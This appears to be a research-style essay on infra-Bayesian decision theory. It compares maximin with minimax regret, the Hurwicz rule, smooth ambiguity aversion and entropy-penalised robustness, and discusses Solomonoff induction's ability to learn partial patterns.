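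In a one-off decision, the two agents are more alike than this suggests. Under fairly mild conditions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a maximin choice is also a best choice for the least favorable distribution in the credal set. Here that distribution gives a chance of 0.5, at which all three choices are worth 0, so a Bayesian who believed in 0.5 could also decline. But if the ticket's price were 0.60, the least favorable chance would be 0.60. The maximin agent therefore acts like a Bayesian whose opinion about the bit oddly changes to match whatever price someone offers.

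An agent that averages can keep losing even if, like a real agent, it sees many bits and learns from them. If the chance of a 1 is fixed at 0.45, the Bayesian will soon notice and switch to betting on 0. This works because the agent assumes that the chance is fixed, which is not part of the incomplete hypothesis. If the chance is instead 0.45 whenever the agent bets on 1 and 0.70 whenever it bets on 0, the share of 1s falls while the agent bets on 1, until the agent's estimate drops below 0.5. It then bets on 0, and the share rises again. In the long run the share stays near 0.5, which takes four bets on 1 for every bet on 0, and the agent loses an average of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16 a bet. The maximin agent loses nothing. Only something that responds to the agent's bets would produce this pattern, so the example has the same limits as the one with Omega.

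### Which average?

The result of spreading probability evenly depends on how the agent describes the problem. The limits of 0.45 and 0.70 correspond to odds of about 0.82 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. If the agent spreads its probability evenly over those odds instead of over the chances, it gives the bit a 0.60 chance of being 1. The expected gain from the bet then rises from 0.15 to 0.20 without any new information.

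Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, raises a related problem from the philosopher John Norton. Someone who has no idea how many words *The Tempest* contains might find 20,000 different lengths plausible and give each a probability of 1/20,000. On learning that the answer is 16,633, this person has to react as if something very improbable had happened, even though they had no opinion about the length. Worse, any eccentric theory that predicted exactly 16,633 words becomes 20,000 times more probable. Benétreau-Dupin concludes that a set of distributions represents ignorance better than an even spread.

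He also warns against making the set too large. A set of every possible distribution includes some that no realistic amount of evidence would shift, so an agent that starts out completely ignorant in this sense stays ignorant. An agent whose only hypothesis is "anything may happen" has the same problem.

Spreading probability evenly over whole sequences also rules out learning. An agent that does this over every possible infinite sequence of odd bits treats them as independent flips of a fair coin. After seeing 999,999 odd bits that were all 1, it would still assign a probability of 1/2 to the next odd bit being 1. A useful average therefore has to favor some patterns over others, and someone has to choose which patterns to favor.

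### Certain that the world is cheap to predict

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent couldn't simply use a mixture over the credal set. She replied that an agent can use only distributions it has the resources to compute, so any mixture it can use is itself a distribution that takes little computation. However many hypotheses the mixture includes, the agent ends up certain that easily computed probabilities describe the world correctly. Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

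A Bayesian doesn't have to expect a simple sequence of observations. They can expect fair coin flips, which almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate. But a Bayesian who expects coin flips is certain that nobody who sees the same bits could predict them any better. An agent with an incomplete hypothesis that describes only the even bits makes no such claim about the odd ones.

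For any predictor, there is a sequence on which this certainty is badly wrong. At each step, the next bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Anyone who can run the predictor can generate this sequence with hardly any extra work, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

The sequence that contradicts Laplace's rule at every step is an easily predicted alternation of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each bit is the one to which the rule assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The rule's first estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to 2/4, so the third bit is 0, then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is 1.

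In the 100-bit guessing game, suppose an averaging agent has learned that the even bits are 0, but each odd bit is the opposite of what it expects. If it always considers one value at least slightly more likely, it gains 50 points on the even bits and loses 50 on the odd ones. A maximin agent that guesses the even bits correctly and passes on the odd ones finishes with 50 points.

One can also build a world where an infra-Bayesian agent does badly, by finding something its hypotheses rule out and making it happen. But assuming that the world has some simple properties is weaker than assuming that an easily computed distribution is right about everything. It also seems to fit ordinary experience better, since people can predict sunrises and bus arrivals without a model of the whole universe.

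### Agents that learn everything on their list and still fail

A skeptic of infra-Bayesianism who still takes this problem seriously constructed three examples of agents that meet the usual standard for learning but do badly in a world outside their hypotheses. An agent meets this standard if its average regret shrinks toward zero as its lifetime grows, whichever of its hypotheses is true. Regret is the agent's extra loss compared with the best policy for that hypothesis.

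In the first two examples, action X has no penalty and action Y loses 1, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X. Its hypotheses all describe bandits, in which the chance of observing a 0 or a 1 depends only on the current action. An agent could play Y as long as its observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switch permanently to X at the first deviation. If the observations are fair coin flips, it expects to play Y only twice. A biased coin wouldn't keep the pattern going much longer, so the agent's average regret is tiny under every hypothesis. But if the observations really do alternate, the agent plays Y forever.

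Giving the agent more hypotheses does not solve the problem. The second example includes every world with a finite number of hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. A two-state machine produces 0, 1, 0, 1, so the agent's old habit would now noticeably increase its regret. But it could have the same habit for a different sequence, with a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. A long stretch of this sequence is extremely unlikely under every finite-state hypothesis, so playing Y during it hardly affects the agent's regret. Yet the sequence follows a simple rule, so a real environment might produce something like it. An incomplete hypothesis can capture part of that rule, such as that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, without describing the rest.

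These two agents show that low regret is a weak guarantee, but they aren't good evidence against maximizing expected utility. No Bayesian who knew that its actions had no effect on the observations would choose Y, since switching to X can only reduce its losses. The first example is also contrived, as its author admitted.

The third agent does maximize expected utility. It still loses 1 for playing Y, and it now loses another 10 for observing a 1. Its actions have no effect on what it observes, but it isn't sure of this. Its observations then spell out a message in Morse code, with a promise that if it plays Y until turn 1,000, it will see only 0s for the next 1,000 turns. The agent does so, but the promise is false. A new message follows with an apology and the same offer for turn 10,000, and so on.

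Whether the agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Suppose the prior includes, for each promise, a fairly likely hypothesis on which that promise is true, and makes such messages very unlikely otherwise. After each new message, the agent might then give the promise a probability of at least 1/2. It compares a loss of 1 now with a half chance of saving 10 at a time ten times as far from the start. With a discount factor of γ per turn, obeying at turn t is worthwhile as long as

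5 · γ^(9t) > 1

When γ is close to 1, this holds until t reaches about (ln 5)/9, or 18%, of the agent's expected lifespan of 1/(1 − γ) turns. An agent that expects to live for a million turns would waste about 179,000 of them. None of its hypotheses involves a trap, so it could have learned any one of them if it had been true.

The prior causes this problem, and using a set of distributions doesn't automatically fix it. An infra-Bayesian agent with an equally strange prior over incomplete hypotheses could fall for the same messages. A prior that favored simple hypotheses might protect either agent, because "the message is true" is hardly simpler than "the opposite of the message is true".

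### Can an average learn half a pattern?

Solomonoff induction is the obvious candidate for a prior that favors simplicity. It considers every program that could produce the observations and weights each L-bit program by 2^(−L). The usual convergence guarantee covers only sequences drawn from a computable distribution. If the even bits follow a rule but the odd bits are uncomputable, the guarantee doesn't apply, and for years nobody knew whether the method would find the rule.

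*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the answer depends on whether Solomonoff induction is normalized. Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or run forever without printing more. Their weight counts toward the bits so far but not toward either possible next bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The unnormalized form leaves this gap, which amounts to giving some probability to the sequence ending. The normalized form rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

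The normalized form learns every computable pattern of this kind. Suppose a program reads the bits so far, either predicts the next one or declines to, and is always right when it predicts. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the probability the normalized form gives to the correct bit converges to 1 on the positions where the program predicts, whatever the other bits are. For example, the program could predict that every even bit is 0, or that every even bit repeats the odd bit before it.

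The unnormalized form can fail even on repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues showed this by building a sequence against the prior. They pick a number n and compute increasingly accurate approximations of the weights. Whenever a possible next bit proves to have a weight above 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each step discards at least that much weight, so the process must stop. By then, the two possible continuations have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n). The string itself has far more weight, because a short program containing only n and these instructions can produce it. After this string, the unnormalized method is therefore almost certain that the sequence is about to end.

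If we join such strings for larger and larger n and write every bit twice, the resulting sequence follows the rule about repeated bits, but the probability of the correct even bit never converges to 1. The missing probability goes to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit, so an agent that guesses the likelier bit will still eventually guess correctly.

The positive result originally depended on a theorem that the authors knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public proof of it, so they prove convergence in another way, which also shows how fast it happens. When a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. When a program of k bits fixes only some of the bits, the sum of the squared errors is still finite, but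 their bound on it grows exponentially with k. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. An agent that averages over complete descriptions can therefore take much longer to learn part of a world than to learn all of a simple one.

These results cover rules that fix a bit exactly, but if each even bit has an 80% chance of being 0, nobody knows whether ordinary Solomonoff induction always learns this. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answers the question for a more powerful version of the method that uses a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would create a contradiction, the device can answer at random.

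Kusum considers incomplete hypotheses that put a computable lower and upper limit on the chance of a 1 at each step, like the limits of 0.45 and 0.70 on the odd bit. If the true environment respects the limits, then with probability 1 the gap between the predictions and the permitted interval shrinks to zero. Write dₜ for the size of this gap at step t. Then

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

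where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. If K + C were 100, the expected number of predictions that missed the interval by more than 0.1 would be under 3,500.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which makes the same predictions but moves any that fall outside the interval to its nearest edge. The copy is one of the hypotheses in the predictor's own mixture, so it has positive weight, and that weight limits how much better than the predictor it can do. The predictor therefore can't keep predicting outside the interval, because the copy's advantage would eventually exceed that limit.

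This is the best answer so far to the claim that averaging over complete hypotheses can't pick up partial regularities. It doesn't refute Kosoy's argument, because that argument was about averages an agent can compute in practice, and the version with an oracle is no more practical than ordinary Solomonoff induction. But Kosoy's 2017 forecaster also learns incomplete hypotheses while issuing a single distribution at each step, so issuing a single distribution doesn't by itself prevent an agent from learning them.

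Good predictions also don't determine how to act. If a hypothesis allows any probability of a 1 from 0.45 to 0.70, predictions of 0.46 and 0.69 both satisfy Kusum's theorem, but the first favors betting on 0 and the second favors betting on 1. An agent that acts on a single prediction will place one of these bets, and an environment that responds to the agent can still make it lose.

Another of Kusum's results limits how much this matters. The predictor is calibrated in the long run on every sequence, even an adversarial one. For example, if it keeps giving probabilities of around 0.7, about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. A sequence that always contradicts the predictor can therefore keep its probabilities near 0.5 but can't keep it confidently wrong. If each bet had a fee of 0.01, the agent would lose only a finite number of bets to such a sequence, because its expected gain from betting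 would eventually stay too small to justify the fee. An ideal averager would therefore also stop betting on the odd bits.

### Does the minimum even make an agent cautious?

AI safety researcher Nate Soares criticized the decision rule itself in a 2014 post, *Knightian uncertainty*. He accepts that people often can't settle on a precise probability and should expect to be surprised, but he thinks taking the minimum is a poor way to deal with this.

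In one of his examples, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and has to open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (expected gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (expected gain $5) | Gain $10 |

An agent that leaves the choice of box completely open compares a minimum of $3 for drawer A with a minimum of $2 for drawer B. It opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99% of cases. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes are equally likely expects $4 from drawer A and $6 from drawer B, so it opens drawer B and takes the safe money.

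Soares concludes that the rule makes an agent defensive about one kind of uncertainty but leaves it willing to gamble on every other kind, so the agent isn't cautious in the ordinary sense. If an agent should avoid ruinous losses, he argues, its utility function ought to reflect how bad they are. Someone who turns down a bet with a slightly positive expected gain in dollars, because a large loss would hurt more than the gains would help, is already maximizing expected utility.

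This is a convincing argument against using maximin to avoid risk. It is less damaging to infra-Bayesianism, which uses the minimum to handle whatever the agent can't describe. An infra-Bayesian could also treat the two boxes as separate hypotheses with equal prior weights, and would then open drawer B as the Bayesian does. But Soares also objects that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is arbitrary. That objection applies to infra-Bayesianism too, because the agent's choice of drawer depends entirely on whether its designer put the boxes in one hypothesis or two.

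In his tennis example, a match between Anabel and another player is already over, and the agent doesn't know who won. It decides that its probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, and leaves open which. It will then refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favor. In Dow and Werlang's terms, the range of prices at which it doesn't trade runs from 0 to 1. If it instead had a separate hypothesis for each result, with a prior weight of even one in a million on each, it would take either bet.

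Soares adds that a maximin agent keeps playing defensively however favorable the world is. He is willing to be just as suspicious as that agent when a bookmaker has studied the agent's brain, but when the coin is ordinary, he plays the odds and gets rich. His criticism holds for an agent with one loose hypothesis, but an agent whose prior also contains narrower ones can find out by betting whether the world is more favorable than the loose hypothesis guarantees.

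An agent can reject maximin and still use a set of distributions. Benétreau-Dupin lists several other rules for choosing with a set. One ranks options by their best case, and an agent using it would bet that the odd bit is 1 because that bet might gain 0.40. Another requires a preference between two options only when one is better under every distribution in the set, so betting on 1, betting on 0 and declining would all be permissible. Other rules mix the worst case with an average. Soares's examples count against maximin but not necessarily against any of these rules.

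### Two bets in a row

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a rational agent can't have a set of probabilities. He used a variant of the Dutch book argument, in which one tries to show that someone's beliefs are irrational by finding a series of bets they would handle badly. In his example, an agent learns that it will be offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

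A Bayesian who cares only about money takes bet A if its probability for H is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Suppose instead that an agent's probabilities for H run from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet's lowest expected gain is then −$2.50, so an agent that judges each bet separately by that figure refuses both and gives up the certain $5 from taking the pair. Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent could do this, and that the plausible rules for acting on a set of probabilities don't rule it out.

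Elga's argument is about belief, but its strength depends on how the agent makes decisions. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin expected utility against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how agents with imprecise probabilities handle a series of choices.

The numbers support them, at least for an agent that looks ahead. If it has taken bet A, adding bet B turns a lowest expected gain of −$2.50 into a certain $5, so it will take bet B as well. If it has refused bet A, it will refuse bet B and end with nothing. So when it is offered bet A, it is choosing between $5 and $0, and it takes the bet. An infra-Bayesian agent, which picks a policy for the whole sequence in advance, does the same.

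The maximin agent still does badly if the second offer comes as a surprise. It refuses bet A, then bet B, and can work out only afterwards that taking both would have guaranteed a profit. A Bayesian would have taken at least one of them, but might have lost money. For example, if its probability for H is 0.7, it takes only bet B and loses $10 when H is false. Surprises like this show that imprecise probabilities can lead an agent to miss gains, but the single bet on the odd bit already showed that.

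### An agent can be wrong about its worst case too

The reader who raised the stroke example pointed out that an agent whose hypotheses miss the truth doesn't know the real worst case either. The bet on the odd bit shows when this matters. Suppose the agent believes the chance of a 1 is between 0.45 and 0.70, but it is actually 0.30. The averaging agent bets on 1 and loses an average of 0.40 per bet, while the maximin agent declines. If both had started with an interval from 0.55 to 0.70, the maximin agent would have calculated an average gain of at least 0.10 per bet, so it would also have bet on 1 and lost 0.40 on average.

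Widening the interval makes this kind of mistake less likely, but it also widens the range of prices at which the agent doesn't trade. An averaging agent avoids this form of the trade-off because it always acts on a single number. However, it can't represent the difference between a number it has good evidence for and one it made up.

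## Would a rule between the worst case and the average do better?

In 2021, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the use of the worst case in his summary of infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter. He liked the idea of leaving features of the world open, but none of the theory's results seemed to him to require the agent to assume the worst about those features. He also doubted that risk aversion justified the assumption, because he thought people's aversion to risk looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

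He suspected that best-case reasoning would work just as well if the rest of the theory changed to match. Perhaps many other rules would too, as long as they didn't take an ordinary average over what the hypothesis leaves open.

### Best cases and predictors

Shah's suggestion works surprisingly well on problems with predictors, which Kosoy and Appel wanted their theory to handle. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. The player can also take an open box that contains $1,000. It is hard to express in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that the predictor is always right, so infra-Bayesians use what they call the Nirvana trick. They leave the prediction open and give the player an infinite reward whenever it is wrong. Murphy would never allow an infinite reward, so the agent plans as if the predictor can't make a mistake.

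Shah asked whether the agent would behave the same way if it assumed the best and incurred an infinite loss for a wrong prediction. Kosoy agreed that it would.

| Player takes | Payoff if the prediction is right | Lowest, if a wrong prediction pays +∞ | Highest, if a wrong prediction pays −∞ | Lowest, if a wrong prediction pays −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | −∞ |
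| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | −∞ |

One of the theory's developers warned against the combination in the last column, where every choice looks equally hopeless. With the other two, the player takes only the closed box, so this problem gives no reason to prefer the worst case.

Kosoy defended the minimum on the grounds that it guarantees a lower bound on the payoff of an agent that has learned a true hypothesis. Best-case reasoning gives only an upper bound. This difference is decisive only for someone who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff, and other rules offer other guarantees.

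### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 2 whatever happens. A risky option gives 10 if some unmodeled feature of the world turns out well and 1 if it turns out badly. The agent's only hypothesis doesn't limit the probability of either outcome.

| Option | Feature turns out well | Feature turns out badly | Lowest | Highest | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
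| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Maximin takes the safe option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Both the even average and the best case favor the risky option. The best case would still favor it if the bad result were −1,000,000, so it is a useless guide to most decisions. The even average favors the safe option once the bad result falls below −6.

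### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. It compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The safe option falls short by 8 if the feature turns out well and by 0 if it turns out badly. The risky option falls short by 0 and 1 respectively. Minimax regret therefore picks the risky option, which leaves the agent at most 1 below the best it could have done.

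With two options and two states, this rule always agrees with an even average, so it also switches to the safe option when the bad result falls below −6. Unlike the average, though, it doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the agent distinguishes nine ways for the feature to turn out badly and gives all ten cases equal weight, the risky option's average falls to 1.9 and an agent using the average chooses the safe option. The largest regrets are still 8 for the safe option and 1 for the risky one, so this rule still chooses the risky option.

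Minimax regret depends on the available options instead. Suppose someone adds a third option, which loses 5 if the feature turns out well and gains 12 if it turns out badly. The largest regrets are now 10 for the safe option, 11 for the risky one and 15 for the new one. The agent therefore switches from the risky option to the safe one, even though it doesn't take the new option and learns nothing about the feature from it.

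Reinforcement learning researchers use minimax regret to generate training environments, and it nearly became the rule in this line of research too. *Minimax forecasting*, a post that predates infra-Bayesianism, cited considerably simpler mathematics as its reason for returning to the plain worst case after an earlier proposal to use minimax regret.

Kosoy replied to Shah that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the example, the reduction works by subtracting the best payoff in each state from every payoff in that column, so 10 from the first column and 2 from the second.

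| Option | Feature turns out well | Feature turns out badly | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Risky | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Maximin on the new numbers chooses the risky option. General infradistributions can represent this subtraction because they can attach to each completion a bonus that the agent receives whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel introduced the bonus to track what the agent would have gained if it had seen different evidence. Here, a bonus of 8 when the feature turns out badly gives the safe option a minimum of 2 and the risky option a minimum of 9, which are the numbers in the last column plus 10.

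The bonus depends on what the agent wants and what it can do. After someone adds the third option, the agent needs a bonus of 2 when the feature turns out well and none when it turns out badly. Its belief has changed, although it has learned nothing about the feature.

### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting the worst case against the best:

score = t · lowest + (1 − t) · highest

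The parameter t measures pessimism as the weight on the worst case, with the remaining weight on the best case. At t = 1 the rule is maximin, and at t = 0 only the best case counts. The risky option scores t + 10(1 − t), or 10 − 9t, so the agent takes it unless t is above 8/9. An agent that gives the worst case 85% of the weight still takes the risk.

Kosoy showed that maximin can reproduce these choices as well. Start with the option that the Hurwicz rule picks and find the completion that is best for it. In the example with t below 8/9, this is the one where the feature is certain to turn out well. Then mix that completion, with weight 1 − t, into the original hypothesis, with weight t. The probability that the feature turns out well now runs from 1 − t to 1, so the lowest expected payoff of the risky option is

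1 + 9(1 − t) = 10 − 9t

which is exactly its Hurwicz score. The general argument is short. Under the new belief, an option's lowest value is t times its old lowest value plus 1 − t times its value in the added completion. This can't exceed its Hurwicz score, and it equals that score for the option the rule picked, so that option still comes out on top.

The new belief is an ordinary infra-Bayesian prior over two hypotheses, one loose and one fully specified. An infra-Bayesian agent that gave a weight of just over 1/9 to "the feature will turn out well" would therefore take the risky option without changing its decision rule. The Hurwicz agent, however, chooses the favorable hypothesis to suit the option it likes, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has its prior before it looks at its options.

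A reader of Kosoy's argument thought it showed that priors favoring simple hypotheses justify rules like Hurwicz's, not that maximin is fundamental. Kosoy replied that she had claimed only that someone who accepts the Hurwicz rule can convert it to maximin, and that the conversion usually keeps simple hypotheses simple. They don't stay simple if the utility function takes a long description. If t is 0, the credal set shrinks to a single distribution, and the agent becomes a Bayesian who is certain of the completion it likes best.

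Choosing t is difficult. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a bit and can bet 1 at even odds on either value. Each bet scores 1 − 2t. With t = 0.4, both bets are worth 0.2, so the agent would pay a fee of up to 0.2 to bet on either side. It would lose steadily to Omega, or to any bookmaker who charges a fee on fair coin flips. With t between 1/2 and 8/9, the agent refuses such bets but still takes the risky option in the earlier example. That range seems sensible, but it comes from deciding how the agent ought to behave in two examples.

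Kosoy later asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn. Roughly, a rule passes her test if the agent's shortfall, measured by the rule itself, shrinks to zero over a long lifetime whichever of the agent's hypotheses is true. She reports that the Hurwicz rule passes for a natural class of environments. Rules under which allowing more possibilities never lowers a policy's value also seem to pass, but she finds them uninteresting because they effectively assume that the environment is favorable. A rule that adds the worst-case values for two different rewards fails in general. She doesn't know whether any other continuous rules pass. If none do, she would count that as a new justification for maximin, although it would support the whole Hurwicz family equally well.

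### Disliking ignorance by degrees

The Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the two extremes. A rule from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, takes every completion into account:

V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [ u(f) ] ) ]

For each distribution π that might be right, the agent calculates the expected utility of an option f. It then applies an increasing function φ to each expected utility and averages the results using weights μ on the distributions. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging over completions. If φ is concave, so that it rises less and less steeply, bad completions count for more than they would in that average.

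The utility function u determines the agent's attitude to ordinary risk, μ represents its beliefs about the candidate distributions, and φ determines how much it dislikes not knowing which one is right. An earlier draft by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) gives the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts. The manager might guess there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. This guess is shakier than knowing that a lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning, so the manager might reasonably treat it more cautiously.

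A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where α measures aversion to this kind of ignorance. If μ gives equal weight to the two states in the example, the risky option is worth as much as a certain payoff of

−(1/α) · ln[ (e^(−10α) + e^(−α)) / 2 ]

| α | Certain payoff equivalent to the risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.50 | Risky |
| 0.1 | 4.52 | Risky |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | Risky |
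| 1 | 1.69 | Safe |
| 5 | 1.14 | Safe |
| Very large | 1.00 | Safe |

The agent switches to the safe option at an α of about 0.69. If μ gave the bad state a weight of only 1%, the agent would switch at about 4.6. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin over the completions to which μ gives positive weight. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maximin as a limiting case with infinite aversion.

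Specifying μ requires weights on completions, which Kosoy thinks an agent smaller than its world can't honestly supply. A concave φ makes poorly chosen weights less harmful, but the rule still needs weights. If the agent again divides the bad state into nine cases and weights all ten cases equally, it plays safe at every positive α.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for this rule and study a special case where the weights are easier to defend. In that case, the decision maker believes data could eventually reveal the true distribution, so μ is a belief about something discoverable. This fits a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, but it might not fit the odd bits in an incomplete hypothesis, which may follow no stable distribution or may depend on what the agent does.

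### Putting a price on the worst case

Another approach keeps the minimum but makes extreme distributions less likely to determine it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize people who rank options by

V(f) = min over distributions p of { E_p [ u(f) ] + c(p) }

Murphy, the adversary, may choose any distribution p, but choosing it adds c(p) to the agent's expected utility. Maximin is the case where c is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. A gentler c rises gradually as p moves away from what the agent considers plausible.

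The best-known version comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, study economies in which households and policymakers know that their models are only approximations. In their version of the penalty, the agent has one reference model q, and

c(p) = θ · R(p‖q)

R is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far p departs from q, and θ controls how much the agent trusts its model. An agent with a large θ stays close to the model's predictions, while one with a small θ prepares for almost anything the model doesn't rule out.

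Suppose the reference model gives the feature an even chance of turning out well, and θ is 2. The minimum for the risky option occurs at a 1.1% chance of a good result. The expected payoff there is 1.10 and the penalty is 1.27, for a total of 2.36 after rounding. The smooth rule gave the same value with α = 0.5. In this example the two rules agree exactly whenever θ = 1/α, because each completion fixes the state with certainty. The agent takes the risky option as long as θ is above about 1.45.

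Strzalecki (2008) gives axioms for the Hansen–Sargent version and shows how to work out its parameters from people's choices. For example, if someone's reference model gives both states an even chance and they would swap the risky option for a guaranteed 2.36 but no less, their θ is 2. This is useful for describing people, but it doesn't help a designer decide what θ should be.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification*, extend maximin to a decision maker who has several models and regards all of them as simplifications. This could help with the problem that an agent may be wrong about its own worst case. In the earlier example, an agent that put the chance of a 1 between 0.55 and 0.70, when it was really 0.30, staked 1 on every bet and lost an average of 0.40. Suppose it also considers chances outside the interval, with a Hansen–Sargent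 penalty measured from the nearest endpoint. For a bet on 1, the relevant endpoint is 0.55, and a stake of s is worth

−θ · ln( 0.55e^(−s/θ) + 0.45e^(s/θ) )

This is highest when s is about 0.1θ. With θ = 5, the agent stakes half as much and loses 0.20 per bet, and with θ = 1, it stakes a tenth as much and loses 0.04. The agent also wins less if the interval is correct.

### All, nothing or something in between

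An agent with a credal set and a utility function that is linear in money never has a reason to stake half the permitted amount. Its lowest expected gain is proportional to its stake, so if a small bet is worth making, the largest permitted bet is better. Kosoy pointed out to Shah that betting everything or nothing is always optimal for a crisp infradistribution.

More general infradistributions allow intermediate bets. In Kosoy's example, an agent has 50 cents and can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit will be 0 or 1. Its belief consists of two weighted outcomes and their mixtures. The agent's money has a weight of 3 in the outcome where the bit is 0 and a weight of 1 in the outcome where the bit is 1.

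| Bet on 1 | Money if the bit is 0, times 3 | Money if the bit is 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 cents | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The best bet is 25 cents. Without the factor of 3, the agent would keep its money, because any bet would lower its minimum.

These weights aren't probabilities and don't add up to 1. Kosoy suggests reading the belief as a guarantee whose size depends on which distribution is true. In the betting example, the agent is guaranteed 75 cents if the bit is 1 but only 25 cents if it is 0. A credal set, by contrast, guarantees the same minimum if the true distribution is anywhere inside the set, and nothing if it is outside. Kosoy compares the weighted beliefs to fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree.

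This flexibility comes from Legendre–Fenchel duality. The height of a concave curve at any point is the minimum of the heights of its tangent lines there. Similarly, under some technical conditions, any monotone concave rule for valuing payoffs is a minimum over ordinary weighted sums, each with its own bonus. The penalized rules and the exponential version of the smooth rule are monotone and concave, so general infradistributions can express them. In the example with θ = 2, one of these weighted sums gives a good result a probability of 1.1% and adds a bonus of 1.27.

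Kosoy used this duality to answer Shah's point about risk aversion. An infra-Bayesian agent can have many degrees of caution while still taking a minimum, because the caution can be part of the belief. For the Hurwicz rule, however, Kosoy's conversion reproduces the agent's choice but not its full ranking of options, because the rule's best-case term isn't concave.

### Guarantees made to order

Kosoy also described a theorem that would extend this to almost any guarantee a designer might want. The designer would list increasingly strict requirements, where requirement n is an expected utility of at least gₙ(μ) in every environment μ, and look for a policy that meets the strictest one possible. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions about the functions gₙ, there is a single infra-Bayesian belief for which the best policy is exactly the one the designer wants. In 2021 Kosoy called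 the theorem unpublished, and there still seems to be no published proof.

One case is easy to prove. Suppose every requirement has the form "at least g(μ) + x in every environment μ", and the designer wants x to be as large as possible. A policy π meets the requirement exactly when

min over μ of [ expected utility of π in μ − g(μ) ] ≥ x

The best policy is therefore a maximin policy with a bonus of −g(μ) for each environment μ. In minimax regret, for example, g(μ) is the best expected utility available in μ. The risky option achieves x = −1 and the safe option x = −8.

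If the theorem holds, Kosoy would be right that the minimum isn't a serious restriction, since a suitable belief can make it reproduce many other goals. Shah would also be right that nothing forces an agent to be as cautious as a credal set makes it. The theorem doesn't settle which guarantee a designer should ask for, and in the example, minimax regret leads to the opposite choice from maximizing the worst-case payoff.

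### What is the belief about?

Shah, still unsatisfied, imagined a sequence in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits come from another agent. We can't model that agent precisely, but we suspect that it slightly favors 1. With ordinary risk aversion, we would make a small bet on 1. A belief that included only what we know might leave the odd bits completely open, and then we would never bet on them. Duality can always produce an infradistribution that leads to the small bet, but Shah asked whether that infradistribution would mean anything.

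One of the developers suggested adding a second hypothesis about the odd bits, which the agent could test with a few bets, as in the 100-bit game. This makes the agent less cautious while each hypothesis remains a claim about the bits. But this approach needs a hypothesis that captures the vague suspicion, and someone still has to choose its weight.

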